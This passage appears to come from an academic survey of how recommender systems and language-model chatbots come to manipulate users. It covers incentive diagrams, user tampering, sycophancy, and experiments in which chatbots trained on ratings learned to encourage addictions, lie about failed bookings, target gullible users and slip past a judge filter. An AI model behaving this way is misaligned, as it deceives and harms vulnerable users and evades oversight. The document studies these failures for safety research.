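Carroll and colleagues give arguments for and against requiring intent in a definition of manipulation. There is no agreed way to measure intent, so a definition that requires it is hard for engineers to use. But a definition without it may include accidents. While a recommender is learning, it tries some videos more or less at random. It might once show a viewer something that harms her without her noticing and also raises its reward. Even a definition that requires an incentive, covertness and harm would count this as manipulation, though the recommender did it by chance and may never do it again.

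This example does not show that manipulation requires intent, because the recommender's behaviour also lacks consistency. Requiring that the behaviour recur, or that training have favoured it, would exclude the accident too.

Some recent work on language models uses the vocabulary of intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately" getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in conversations, defines it as strategic, covert influence towards the manipulator's "predefined goals". It credits this definition to Carroll and colleagues, though they left open whether to require intent. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) refers to covert optimisation for an objective that the user doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to. Its framework doesn't require every case to have every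 feature of manipulation.

### How to draw an incentive

Researchers often study incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of what a system decides, what its decisions affect and what it gets rewarded for. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the method. For a video recommender, it works roughly like this:

1. Draw a square for the decision, which is the choice of video.
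2. Draw circles for the relevant facts about the world, such as the viewer's opinions and mood.
3. Draw a diamond for the reward, such as the number of minutes she watches.
4. Draw an arrow from one shape to another wherever the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the square means that the system has this information when it decides. The arrows must never form a loop.

In the finished diagram, an arrow runs from the video straight to the minutes watched, because some videos are more interesting than others. A second path runs from the video to the viewer's state of mind and then to the minutes watched. Everitt and colleagues prove that an "instrumental control incentive" to influence her state of mind is possible if and only if a path from the decision to the reward runs through it. The incentive is instrumental because influencing the viewer is a means to getting reward. Even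 with such a path, whether there is an incentive depends on the probabilities and rewards involved.

The exact definition applies to a system that makes the best possible decisions for its reward. Such a system has an instrumental control incentive on the viewer's state of mind if, with its decision unchanged, its expected reward would be different were her state of mind what it would have been after some other decision.

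This analysis treats the system as if it picked whatever brings the most reward. Kenton and colleagues note that this is an example of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The system needn't contain anything like a desire for reward, as long as the prediction is good.

### A recommender with two steps

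Suppose a recommender shows a viewer one video now and another later. The first can be neutral or incendiary. An incendiary video is slightly less pleasant to watch, but it leaves her agitated, and agitated people watch for longer afterwards. The numbers are invented:

| First video | Minutes now | Minutes later | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Incendiary | 8 | 15 | 23 |

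If the recommender's reward counts only the minutes she watches now, the neutral video is the better choice. If it counts both sessions equally, the incendiary video is better by three minutes. Engineers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The incendiary video then earns more reward when 8 + 15γ is greater than 10 + 10γ, or when γ is above 0.4.

The far-sighted recommender shows the incendiary video and gets 23 minutes of viewing. Suppose the viewer still watched that video for eight minutes but was afterwards as calm as if she had seen the neutral one. The total would be 8 + 10 = 18 minutes. The five-minute difference comes entirely from her state of mind, so by the definition, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on it. The short-sighted recommender doesn't, because its reward doesn't depend on what she does later.

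An incentive in this sense can exist even when the manipulative choice yields less reward. If the agitated viewer later watched for only 11 minutes, the incendiary video would lead to 19 minutes of viewing in total and the neutral one to 20, so the best recommender would leave her calm. But if she could somehow watch the neutral video and still become agitated, the total would be 21. Her state of mind therefore affects the reward, so there is still an incentive under the definition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

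*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a definition that avoids this result. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. Suppose our viewer would have stayed calm without the recommender, and her agitation counts as a change in her preferences. The incentive then exists when she later watches for 15 minutes but not when she watches for 11. However, this definition also counts side effects. If the videos people watched longest also made them fond of jazz, and that fondness had no effect on how long they watched, the recommender would have an incentive for influence under this definition but not under Everitt and colleagues'.

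### Would a recommender learn to do this?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that it is easy to leave the user's mind out of the diagram by mistake. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because he saw his friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that clicks don't reveal, and an arrow to it from earlier recommendations, because reading articles can change those interests. The diagram then shows a path from the recommendation through the user's hidden interests to later clicks.

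Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender changes people's interests or opinions as a means to more reward. They call tampering "learnable" if the recommender could raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if it has learned to make at least one recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

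In a simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for the others. Right-wing articles made him more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent.

Tampering could produce more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at 40 per cent would produce about 12. Suppose, for example, that ten right-wing articles were enough to bring this user to the maximum. They would produce about one click, but the remaining 20 left-wing articles would produce 15, for a total of 16.

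The recommender learned a strategy much like this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, and in the second half showed them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user couldn't be polarised in this way, and the recommender mostly showed him what he already liked. It used the same strategy on simulated users it hadn't been trained on.

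Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude strategy that chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source. The crude strategy earned similar rewards, so tampering gained the recommender little, but the recommender kept learning to tamper when training was repeated.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulation, drawing on research which found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people. The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use a way to increase its reward by changing people's opinions, when one exists. It doesn't show how strongly real readers would react. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy. The more complex versions that companies use have no such guarantee, so they might settle on a harmless strategy even where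 tampering would bring more reward.

### Short-sighted systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that rewarding a recommender only for what happens now, which the two-step example seems to suggest as a solution, can fail to prevent the problem. A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict.

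Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. Making a recommender short-sighted is meant to keep its incentive to change users hidden.

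In one experiment testing whether such incentives stay hidden, simple learners played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous moves. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but led to one point less in the next. Training rewarded only the current round's score, so the learners should have learned to defect, and they almost always did.

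Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training. They trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With this loop, cooperation often became common. Each learner's own training was still short-sighted, but learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the outer loop kept copying them.

In a simulated news service, the outer loop also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that the outer loop can increase them.

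A company could create an outer loop without thinking of it as training. Suppose it tests two short-sighted recommenders, one of which shows incendiary videos because it overestimates how long people will watch them at first. If the company keeps whichever recommender gets more total viewing over a month, it will keep the one that shows incendiary videos, which gets 23 minutes to the other's 20. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about how companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems.

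### Incentives and manipulation

A system may never learn to manipulate people, even if doing so would earn it more reward. It may have too little data or capacity, or it may settle on a strategy that small changes don't improve.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that a system can behave manipulatively without an incentive to do so. Even before training, a system with random settings has a tiny probability of behaving in an extremely manipulative way, though Pepp and colleagues would call that an accident rather than manipulation. The copied guilt trip is a more realistic example. A model trained to predict text isn't rewarded for making anyone feel guilty, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the reader's feelings.

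Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so incentives are worth studying even if they don't belong in the definition.

The larger problem is that harmless and useful systems also have incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises and gets rewarded when she learns more. Its choice of exercise affects what she believes about fractions, which affects her test score and so its reward. Like the recommender, the program affects its reward by influencing a person's mind, but it would be useless if it didn't change her beliefs, and she may even have asked it to.

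The tutor and the recommender differ in how they influence people. The exercises improve the student's reasoning about fractions, while the incendiary video keeps the viewer watching by agitating her. Kenton and colleagues' three reasons are one way to draw this distinction. Some researchers would cautiously treat all intentional influence on people as manipulative, but that would include the influence of every good tutor.

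### Diagrams for language models

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models. Ward, Everitt and colleagues have since used them to analyse training on human feedback, including the training of language models, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. A reply affects the reader's state of mind, which affects her rating. Because she reads the reply before she rates it, the incentive to influence her exists even if the conversation ends after one exchange. Short-sightedness protected the viewer in the two-step example, but it doesn't protect Priya, because her pleasure at being praised affects her rating straight away.

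Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that ordinary training over many steps gives a system an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Their method, which they tested partly on language models, scores each step separately and includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The system then has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the scores for that step. But the overseer's judgement is one of those scores, so the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't cure sycophancy in single replies.

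These results depend on having the right diagram, and with language models it is often unclear what the diagram should include. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws training on human feedback differently. In its diagram, a path runs from the model's reply, through features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, to a reward model's score. No person's state of mind lies on this path. This diagram would imply that training rewards control over style, whereas Ward and colleagues conclude that it rewards control over people.

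The two diagrams fit different ways of training. If a company trains directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, each reply reaches a person before it gets a score. If the company uses a reward model, a program scores the reply and nobody has to read it, so the reply can't earn reward by changing anyone's mind. In that case there is no instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind.

But the chatbot may learn to flatter people anyway, because the reward model learned from raters who liked flattery. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that when a recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, the predictions must not already include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The chatbot's scores already include the effect of flattery on past raters. Training may therefore produce flattery even when the diagram has no path through the user's mind.

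It is also unclear how the diagram should divide up a user's mind. If Priya's whole state of mind is one circle, empty praise and facts about shop rents both influence her through it, and the diagram can't distinguish them. We could draw one circle for her beliefs and another for her mood, but her mood affects which facts she notices, so the two aren't fully separate. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may represent the world in terms that don't match ours. Its planning might then influence someone's mind without looking like planning to do so.

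Looking inside the models may help. Carroll and colleagues cite research suggesting that a language model trained only on records of a board game had learned to represent the positions on the board. The researchers knew what to look for because the rules of the game define a position. Researchers have no comparable agreed description of a user's beliefs, preferences and moods.

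## Does manipulation emerge from training when nobody plans it?

An incentive diagram can show that training would reward influence over people, but a model might still never learn to influence them. To find out whether it does, researchers compare a model's replies before and after training. They also have to work out what caused any change. If a chatbot tells a gambler to keep playing, it may be copying an encouraging friend from a novel, or training may have made such replies common because gamblers liked them.

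### What models do before an audience rates them

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write campaign speeches from politicians' biographies. Before any voter had reacted to a speech, 27 per cent of Qwen's and 23 per cent of Llama's already contained charged populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people". Real campaign speeches are full of such phrases, so the models were probably imitating them, and could have learned to do so without their developers wanting it.

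Both models had already gone through their developers' later training, which may have favoured rousing prose, so imitation isn't the only possible explanation. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues provide better evidence. Both groups compared training stages and found sycophancy in models before preference training, which shows that the behaviour can appear without anyone planning or rewarding it.

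### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what approval adds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their tests. They then trained it further on ratings from users, played by other language models, in four settings:

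| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user feels drawn to a harmful habit | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking: the ticket system fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, change the subject or put the user off the trip |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
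| Politics: the user has strong views | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot replied to users in thousands of different situations, which another model had written in advance. A model playing the user then rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, and started again with the updated chatbot.

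Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wonders about selling her pharmacy's medication to buy more. The trained chatbot tells her this is like a temporary loan and explains how to keep anyone from noticing. Training also made the larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

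### How the chatbot found susceptible users

Many real people would not thank a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into "gameable" ones, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them in their addiction, and others, who rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

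The chatbot could tell users apart by notes about each one. In one pair of test cases, a restaurant owner has gone three days without methamphetamine and is so tired that he fears losing his job. When the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance and treating its words as absolute truth, the chatbot tells him to take a small dose. When they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it urges him not to and suggests exercise or meditation.

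Some invented ratings show why training would produce this split. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If the chatbot knows only that 2 per cent of users are gameable, encouragement averages about 2.1 and honest advice about 7.9. Encouragement has the higher expected rating only when the probability that this user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A chatbot that can find clues strong enough to push the probability past that point will therefore get the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently.

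The chatbot can learn to identify gameable users from a clue unrelated to weakness. In one version of the experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned this difference faster than it had learned to recognise gullible people. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

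"Targeting the vulnerable" is a slightly misleading description of these results, because the chatbot learned to respond to whatever predicted a high rating, whether that was dependence on a therapist or a lucky red armband. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation partly as exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The chatbot's replies exploited such weaknesses, but it didn't have to recognise them as weaknesses.

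A rare group may also be less protected in a large product than its percentage suggests. In their online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. Similarly, a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training text is about the city.

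### Whose plan was it?

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour, and they gave the simulated users preferences that rewarded it. They wrote that one gameable user wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". They told the booking assistant that users couldn't see error messages and would know about a failure only if it told them. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone writing manipulative replies or asking for them, but not that it arises from an innocent design. A firm that trained on ratings from people with such preferences could get the same result without planning it.

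The evidence that reward explains the behaviour is strong. The chatbot mostly behaved well at first, and after training it gave opposite advice to two groups whose ratings favoured opposite advice. This would be hard to explain by imitation alone.

But the ratings didn't always depend on anything like manipulation. In the political setting, the users preferred to hear their own views, so the chatbot could earn a high rating without changing what they thought. In the booking setting, a lie earned a high rating because the user didn't know that the booking had failed. In the advice setting, the chatbot earned higher ratings when it got an undecided user to do something harmful. The booking and advice results are much better examples of what Pepp and colleagues call manipulation, which is behaviour explained partly by its influence on people's decisions. Even in those settings, the users were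 language models, so no person's reasoning suffered.

*Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, goes a little further and says that if users can be tricked into giving positive feedback, "the system will try to do that". But the training method doesn't require the system to try, since it only makes replies that get positive feedback more common.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of a plan. They told a chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write down its reasons before replying, and to keep asking itself why it had its goals. It occasionally wrote that it wanted to exploit the user's vulnerabilities, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for him. In one test, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the chatbot usually concluded that the doctors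 were wrong. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They warn that such written reasons may not be what produces a reply, so the notes are weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate the user. The notes are also weak evidence that it did not, since people who manipulate others often tell themselves that it is for the others' good.

### What happened when the researchers tried to prevent it

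Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The tests were poor at finding the problem anyway, because they didn't include the users with whom the chatbot misbehaved. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training.

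The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking and advice settings the judge missed subtle steering. In the booking setting, the judge could see the error messages from failed bookings, and its instructions said that hiding them counted as deception. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the destination.

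In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still learned to behave badly even though the judge removed most of the bad examples. According to the summary posted online, slightly more encouraging replies may have consistently beaten slightly less encouraging ones among those the judge let through. The chatbot may then have extended this pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on.

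*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also used gameable users, and reports that safety training can reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment. It found that harmfulness only partly explained what these users rewarded. Users who wanted encouragement also gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or deflected, and higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. Some harmful advice may therefore have become more common during training because its style was direct and attentive.

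### Would real users do the same?

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking system always fails, and people who take up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice always enjoy it enough to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. They argue that a model can learn to manipulate even if only a small minority of users can be gamed. This is a good reply if such users exist and a model can recognise them, and both seem likely. But it doesn't show how often models in real products would learn this behaviour, because real developers combine users' ratings with many other signals.

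Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because it would have been unethical to let a chatbot encourage people's addictions. Instead they point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those people were judging factual and coding answers, and the model had no information about them individually. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit, because users tell a chatbot so much about themselves.

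We also can't learn much from these experiments about influence that builds up slowly, such as a chatbot gradually making someone like Priya too sure of herself. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried rewarding results over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase noticeably.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update concerns real users, though only the company can check it. Besides the new signal from users' ratings, the update included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

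The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings look good.

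On this account, nobody planned the flattery, and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. But users' approval may have favoured it twice, first when ratings helped train the model and again when trial users' reactions persuaded OpenAI to release the model. The release decision worked like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where repeatedly selecting the best performers brought back behaviour that the main training had discouraged.

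The evidence that reward caused the flattery is weaker here than in the simulations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't report retraining the same model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have been the obvious check. Its account also doesn't show why users approved. They may have stopped thinking critically when the chatbot praised them, or just liked its manner.

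In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But in the two-step recommender example, agitating the viewer was worthwhile only because later viewing counted, so optimizing for the long term can also create incentives to manipulate.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem in another chat product with real users. The product's developers built a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up, but found it unsuitable as a direct training target. One reason was that people tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Training on the predictions reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The developers now use the predictions only as one of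 several scores for ranking candidate replies.

Here, reward can explain the flattery even if the flattery's effect on people doesn't. Users may have pressed the button because they had finally got what they wanted, and the flattery happened to be there at the time. If so, it is like the praise that spreads only because it comes with a useful list, and it doesn't meet Pepp and colleagues' condition. Someone who saw only the trained chatbot couldn't tell whether the flattery had led users to press the button.

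### Competing for customers, voters and likes

A firm might also train for things other than approval. Besides the campaign speeches, El and Zou had their two models write sales pitches from product descriptions and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message.

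The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the facts. This table gives the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged before training and after training with the second method:

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
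| New figures in speeches | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| New figures in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The changes look larger in El and Zou's summary because it gives relative increases. They describe the rise in new figures in Qwen's posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, as "188.6% more disinformation". That trained version of Qwen beat the original in 57.5 per cent of contests for likes. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training runs. In the run with the larger sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent.

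The behaviour was unplanned in that nobody asked for false claims, but it is less clear that the audience's choices explain it. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent while its success in selling barely changed. Llama's posts won more likes after training but contained fewer new figures. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, but on average the use of new figures in speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

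El and Zou compared their two training methods with each other and with the original models, but every trained copy had learned from messages that the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show whether those preferences mattered. If that copy also misrepresented products more often, further training alone might be making the models less careful about facts.

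El and Zou tested one result with real people. The trained version of Llama won 56 per cent of 925 choices by 38 participants, close to its result with simulated customers, so what the model learned about selling carried over to people. The test doesn't show that false claims made the pitches more attractive, and El and Zou note that real customers may know enough to punish invented claims.

Simulated customers also can't leave without buying, as real shoppers can. El and Zou told their simulated customers, whose characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, that they would buy one of the two products. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers' decisions with real purchases, takes its title from this problem.

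### How do experimenters decide what counts?

El and Zou's labels depend heavily on wording. GPT-4o labeled a speech or post as disinformation if it introduced any figure that wasn't in the source. This rule catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also catch a correct figure from outside the source. A speech counted as populist if it used phrases such as "take back", whether or not they were fair to the candidate. Both are reasonable to count, but a rise in either isn't necessarily a rise in manipulation.

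El and Zou checked a hundred of the labels by hand. People mostly agreed with GPT-4o, except on encouragement of unsafe acts, where the model missed four of the ten posts that people flagged.

In the advice setting, Williams and colleagues could measure effect by counting how often simulated users did the harmful thing. For most other behaviour, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge the conversation. It counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it also had information showing that the user was gullible. They estimate that without this information, the measured rate could never have risen above about 85 per cent.

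*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The experiments involved people in Britain, the United States and India, and some of their decisions had real stakes. With both measurements, the researchers could examine whether the techniques were associated with the changes, which neither measurement could show alone.

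None of these measures would satisfy Klenk, who thinks the same words can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. A judge that reads a single reply can't see why the chatbot chose it. The pairs of matched users come closer to showing this. The restaurant owner's addiction, job and question stayed the same, but the chatbot's advice reversed when the notes about his character changed. One could object that a person's character is relevant to what he should do, although being easily led is hardly a reason to take methamphetamine. That objection doesn't apply to the version with favourite colours, because liking red gives nobody a reason to gamble or drink. The chatbot's advice to those users therefore wasn't an attempt to show them their reasons.

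## Can a language model agent have manipulative aims?

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged an addict when its notes suggested that he would reward this, and urged restraint when they didn't. We would naturally say that it wanted high ratings and picked whatever advice would get them. If this is literally true, someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention can agree that some AI systems manipulate people. This question matters especially for agents, which are language models that can take many steps towards a goal by themselves, such as running programs and writing to people.

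Suppose Rosa tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It answers, "After everything I've done for you, you're just going to leave?" She feels guilty and stays another half-hour. Did the chatbot aim to keep her there?

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that the thing will do what it was built to do, which is how you know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, you treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. For example, you can often predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and sees that its queen is under attack, which is far easier than tracing the currents in its chips.

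The intentional stance is useful only if it helps us predict what a chatbot will do in circumstances we haven't seen yet. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary software but not for language models, because in practice people can't tell a model's output from a human's. This isn't a very good reason, since a recorded announcement also sounds exactly like a person, and the best way to predict it is still to treat it as a recording.

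Interpretationists think a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to explain or predict its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this view doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state. They think that if the view is correct, there is some evidence that language models have intentions.

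Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended an interpretationist approach to ChatGPT in 2025. In Berger's summary, they argue that beliefs and desires explain people's behaviour better than neurons do, and likewise explain a chatbot's behaviour better than the numbers inside it do. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, claiming that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They note that we already say a chatbot understood a question or acknowledged its mistake, and that it is awkward to avoid talking this way.

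The way people ordinarily talk about models is weak evidence that they have aims, since people also say that a printer refuses to print. The argument that beliefs and desires explain models' behaviour is better, but it depends on how well those explanations work. Goldstein and Lederman themselves discuss failures and instabilities in models' behaviour that are hard to reconcile with beliefs and desires. Dung and Thormann (2026) use the term "inflationists" for people who give mental states a key role in explaining models' successes. Opponents of inflationism can explain the same successes by patterns in the training text, or by saying that the model is playing a character.

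*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks separately whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. It argues that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation. But the chatbot could represent Rosa's guilt without aiming to cause it, so we also need to know what guides its replies.

### Does the chatbot only continue text?

On one view, a language model passes on what people have written, like a printing press. The chatbot's guilt trip would then be a line that many people have written before, with no new intention behind it. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text the model learned from. They think new names are harder for it to explain. If a model makes up a name for something nobody has named before,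 no earlier text connects the name to the thing, whereas an intention to name it would make that connection.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models have no intentions of the kind that moral responsibility requires. He compares a model's output to a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, by contrast, the thought means something to her. Keshet adds that a model doesn't recognise what it writes as its own or stand by it.

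The title refers to how a model writes. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Keshet is right that picking at random isn't choosing. But suppose the chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of producing a guilt trip when Rosa is leaving and a 1 per cent chance when she is staying. The random pick explains why she got a guilt trip tonight and a friendly goodbye yesterday, but not why the probability depends on whether she is leaving. To find an aim, we should look at that dependence, which would still need explaining if the developers removed the randomness by making the program always pick the likeliest text.

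Keshet also argues that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training. That describes training by imitation, but training by reward samples replies from the model and scores them. Guilt trips can then become more likely because they keep people like Rosa in the conversation.

Keshet could reply that reward only produces more complicated patterns, which still mean nothing to the system. He says the intentional stance is useful for prediction but doesn't show that a system's beliefs are meaningful to it. An interpretationist would answer that if the stance predicts the system's behaviour well, there is nothing more to show. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this, but we can still test whether the chatbot's behaviour is organised around keeping Rosa.

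### Defining intention precisely

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by an agent's reasons for acting. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, since he wouldn't want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

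Ward and colleagues build partly on Hal Ashton's work on what a definition of intent for algorithms should do. Ashton thinks that to intend an outcome, an agent must foresee that its action can cause it, and that an agent who intends an end also intends the steps that lead to it. He distinguishes direct intent from indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so their definition leaves out these side effects.

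They also try to correct a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which says that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the thing in question, the outcome could happen under its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation), and no possible outcome would be better for the agent. Suppose Rosa sometimes falls asleep with the app open, which earns the chatbot more reward than anything else, but the chatbot can't make her fall asleep. The 2018 definition still implies that the chatbot intends her to stay in the app by falling asleep, and that it doesn't intend the extra half-hour it gets by making her feel guilty.

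Ward and colleagues' own definition has three conditions. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with a set of situations, and the given situation is one of those paired with this outcome.
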